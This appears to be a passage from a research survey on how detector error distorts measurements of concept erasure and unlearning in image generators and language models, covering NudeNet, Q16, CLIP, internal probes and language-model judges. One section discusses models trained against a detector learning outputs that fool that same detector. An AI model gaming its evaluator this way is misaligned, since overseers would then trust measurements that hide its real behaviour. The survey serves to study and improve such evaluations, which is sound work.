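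The stricter check requires agreement between several signals from NudeNet and LlavaGuard, a model that can answer questions about pictures. On 83 labelled pictures, it found 15 of the 19 that showed nudity and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds using the same 83 pictures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. But if all 36 of NudeNet's detections had been correct, the stricter check should have found about 28 of them at that rate. Most of the detections were therefore almost certainly false.

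*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found the opposite problem when it tested a nudity detector on real images. The detector's overall accuracy was 68%. It missed 21% of what it should have found but made false detections only 0.11% of the time. (These percentages don't add up to 100%, probably because they count different things, such as whole images and individual body parts.) So a detector can miss a lot of nudity in ordinary photographs and still produce many false alarms on images from an edited generator.

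Studies also differ in how high NudeNet's confidence score must be for a detection to count. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raised it to 0.8 because lower settings produced many false positives.

The list of body parts varies too. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine, including feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only female breasts, genitals and the anus. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports its detections by body part, so we can compare the two definitions on the same pictures:

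| Method | All nine body parts | Breasts (female), genitals and anus only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,042 | 286 |
| SLD, medium strength | 744 | 186 |
| UCE | 646 | 326 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 36 |

SLD steers pictures away from unsafe content during generation. UCE works better than SLD on the longer list but much worse on the shorter one, where it has more detections than the base model. Armpits and bellies make up 680 of the base model's 1,042 detections, so an edit that mostly added sleeves and longer shirts would seem to remove a lot of nudity.

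As described in the previous section, Q16 doesn't distinguish one kind of harm from another. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses it to score six harm categories, though not nudity. An edit that removed only blood from pictures could therefore lower the scores for violence, self-harm and shocking content.

Combining two detectors can increase or reduce false alarms, depending on the rule used. The nudity-erasure experiment in the previous section counted a picture as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless pictures and their errors are independent, this rule wrongly flags 19%. Requiring both to agree would reduce this to 1%, but would also miss more harmful pictures.

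Detectors for ordinary objects can respond to the surroundings instead of the object. Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the erased concept and had each edited image generator fill the gap. Models edited with STEREO and gradient ascent drew little or nothing meaningful there, but an image classifier still recognised the concept in 64% and 62% of the pictures, respectively, compared with 78% for the original model. The classifier processed the whole picture, so the unmasked part was often enough for it to recognise the concept. Xiang and colleagues found that a classifier labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench, and they chose not to report detailed numbers for that concept.

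Erasure methods can rank differently depending on the detector. Of the seven methods Lu and colleagues compared, gradient ascent produced pictures with the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept, which suggests weak erasure. But the image classifier recognised the concept in only 0.6% of those pictures, the second-lowest rate. Lu and colleagues argue that methods like gradient ascent push the model towards a nearby substitute. A picture of a similar object could score highly on CLIP without the classifier giving it the erased label.

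Poor image quality can also be mistaken for successful erasure. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *TEA* that some methods seem to erase celebrities partly because the resulting models stop producing faces at all. A detector that checks only for the celebrity would count an image with no face as a success.

### Probes after an edit

An internal probe reads activations directly, so a change in writing style can't distort its readings in the same way. But an edit can move the activations the probe was trained on. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and a probe detects malware when the first is above 7. Before an edit, a malware request has the activation (10, 0). Afterwards it has (6, 8), which has the same length but a different direction. The old probe reads 6 and misses the request, although a new probe along (0.6, 0.8) would still read 10.

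The opposite error is also possible. If fine-tuning adds 3 to the first number for every prompt, a harmless request whose first number was 5 now has an 8, and the old probe flags it. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning for different traits moved activations partly in a common direction. If a harm probe overlapped with that direction, its readings would change in every category, which would look like broad spillover.

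Retraining the probe after the edit avoids this problem. Farashah and colleagues edited an image generator's text encoder to make prompts mentioning nudity resemble matched prompts without it. They then trained new linear classifiers on each version of the encoder and converted the error rate $\varepsilon$ on held-out prompts into a distance:

$$d = 2\,(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

The distance is 2 if the classifier makes no mistakes, 1.6 if its error rate is 10%, and 0 if it does no better than chance. After the edit, the distance between matched prompts fell at every transformer layer. The distance between nudity prompts and unrelated captions stayed close to 2, so the edit hadn't made all prompts look alike.

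The old probe is still worth keeping because a new probe shows whether the activations still contain the information, but not whether the rest of the model can use it. In the malware example, if later layers also used only the first number, the edit would weaken their signal, and the old probe would predict the model's behaviour better than the new one. Reporting results from both probes would help distinguish lost information from information that has moved.

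### When training and measurement share an embedding

Detector error is especially hard to notice when the detector and the model represent concepts in the same way. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP model's text encoder to turn prompts into embeddings. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses the same CLIP model to identify the objects in its pictures, and Q16 is also built on it.

CLIP scores a picture against a word by comparing their embeddings. Suppose "horse" and "donkey" have a cosine of 0.8, as in the earlier example, and an edit shifts a picture's embedding by 1 away from "horse". The picture's score for "donkey" then falls by 0.8, even if the donkey in the picture looks the same. Measured damage would follow the overlap between concepts because that overlap is built into CLIP. The effect is smaller if CLIP is only used to pick the best of several labels, since a lower score for "donkey" may still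 be the highest.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* measures overlap in Stable Diffusion using activations that depend on CLIP embeddings, and it also uses CLIP to score damage. Some of the relationship between overlap and damage could therefore come from CLIP itself. The pictures of related concepts that failed completely are harder to explain this way. Saha and colleagues' results are less likely to be an artifact of CLIP, because three other detectors gave similar figures.

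The risk is greater when training rewards a lower score on the detector, or selects examples using it. A model can then learn to produce outputs that the detector misclassifies. Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift using edited photographs in which a celebrity detector no longer recognised her, then measured success with the same detector. The model may have lost the ability to draw her face, but it could also have learned to draw her in a way that this detector fails to recognise. Ratings by people, or a different face-recognition system, would distinguish the two.

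The same problem can arise with language models. In their reinforcement learning runs, Hunter and colleagues used a judge's score for one trait as the reward and then used the same judge to measure all the others. If the judge tends to score confidence as both narcissism and power-seeking, training for either trait would raise both scores. This could explain some of the symmetry they found under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning. Using a different judge for evaluation would test this.

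### Separating real from apparent changes

Human labels allow a researcher to correct for detector error. Rearranging the first formula in this section gives

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the opening example, the detector's measured rate was 19.8% after $f$ had risen to 0.12. The corrected rate is (0.198 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.12), or 10%, so the actual rate had not changed. The correction works only if people label outputs from both the original and the edited model in every category, because the error rates may differ. The labellers shouldn't know which model produced each output.

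The precision of $f$ depends on the number of labels. If people check 100 harmless answers and find that the detector wrongly flagged 12, the margin of error on $f$ is about six percentage points, which is large compared with the nine-point false change in the example. Checking 400 harmless answers would halve the margin.

A second detector is cheaper than human labels, but it is most useful if it makes different errors from the first. A phrase list and a language-model judge are therefore a better pair than two judges with the same instructions. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* points out that two detectors may place the boundary between acceptable and harmful pictures differently, so disagreement doesn't always mean that one is wrong.

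Baselines with random edits or harmless training can also reveal detector errors, provided they change the outputs in ways similar to the targeted edit. Orgad and colleagues' random pruning left their models' abilities intact, so it couldn't show how StrongREJECT would score a model that had become incoherent for unrelated reasons. Pruning random weights until the answers were as incoherent as the targeted model's could show this.

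Floor and ceiling effects can hide spillover or distort comparisons. When Mushtaq and colleagues targeted physical safety in Qwen, refusals fell from 100% to 71% on toxicity and from 35% to 7% on sensitive content. The drops are almost equal in percentage points, but the model lost 29% of its refusals on toxicity and 80% on sensitive content. A category at 100% may also change internally before its refusal rate falls. Joad and colleagues avoided this problem in their steering tests by choosing prompts with a starting refusal rate of 50%, which could move either way.

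Hunter and colleagues used log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. This makes changes near a ceiling visible but also magnifies small detector errors there. When they tested whether spillover was symmetric, they excluded some near-zero effects on traits whose original scores were mostly within five points of either end of the judge's scale. Such a trait can move in only one direction, so a near-zero effect is uninformative.

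Even a perfect detector can't find damage in areas the test questions don't cover. Su and colleagues cite evidence that fixed benchmarks such as MMLU can miss knowledge lost through unlearning. A finding of no spillover is more convincing if the questions include subjects close to the target.

Wybitul and colleagues avoided most of these problems by measuring how well each model predicted text, relative to its own performance before unlearning. This measure doesn't require judging whether an answer is harmful or a refusal. It suits bodies of knowledge such as biology better than harm categories, where the model's response to a request matters most.

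Among the experiments on harm categories, Mushtaq and colleagues' results and the nudity-erasure results in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* are especially vulnerable to detector error. The table shows the main studies' controls and an important weakness remaining in each.

| Study | How it scored outputs | Controls | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuard | Human checks; random directions and features; steering tests that start at 50% | Requests for missing information can count as refusals |
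| Khindkar and Povarova | Refusal phrases | Language-model judge as a second detector; random features | Only 20 prompts of each kind |
| Orgad and colleagues | StrongREJECT | Random pruning; pruning lower-ranked weights; pruning for factual knowledge | Some pruned models became incoherent on harmful requests |
| Mushtaq and colleagues | Language-model judge | General-knowledge accuracy; refusals of harmless prompts | No harmless-training baseline; different scoring for bias and toxicity; some categories start at 100% |
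| Wang and colleagues | Language-model judge and refusal phrases | Training on ordinary harmless data | No check on the quality of answers after training |
| Hunter and colleagues | Language-model judge | Second judge; human spot checks; neutral training data; floor and ceiling exclusions | The judges share instructions and may share errors |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Loss on text | Same data and unlearning methods for all models; each compared with its own starting loss | Doesn't measure refusals or harmful answers |
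| *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* | NudeNet or Q16 | Accuracy on ordinary objects after equally strong edits | A flag doesn't show which harm is present |
| Saha and colleagues | CLIP | Three other detectors | Tests everyday objects, not harms |
| Lu and colleagues (image erasure) | CLIP and an image classifier | Two detectors; unrelated concepts | The detectors sometimes rank methods differently |
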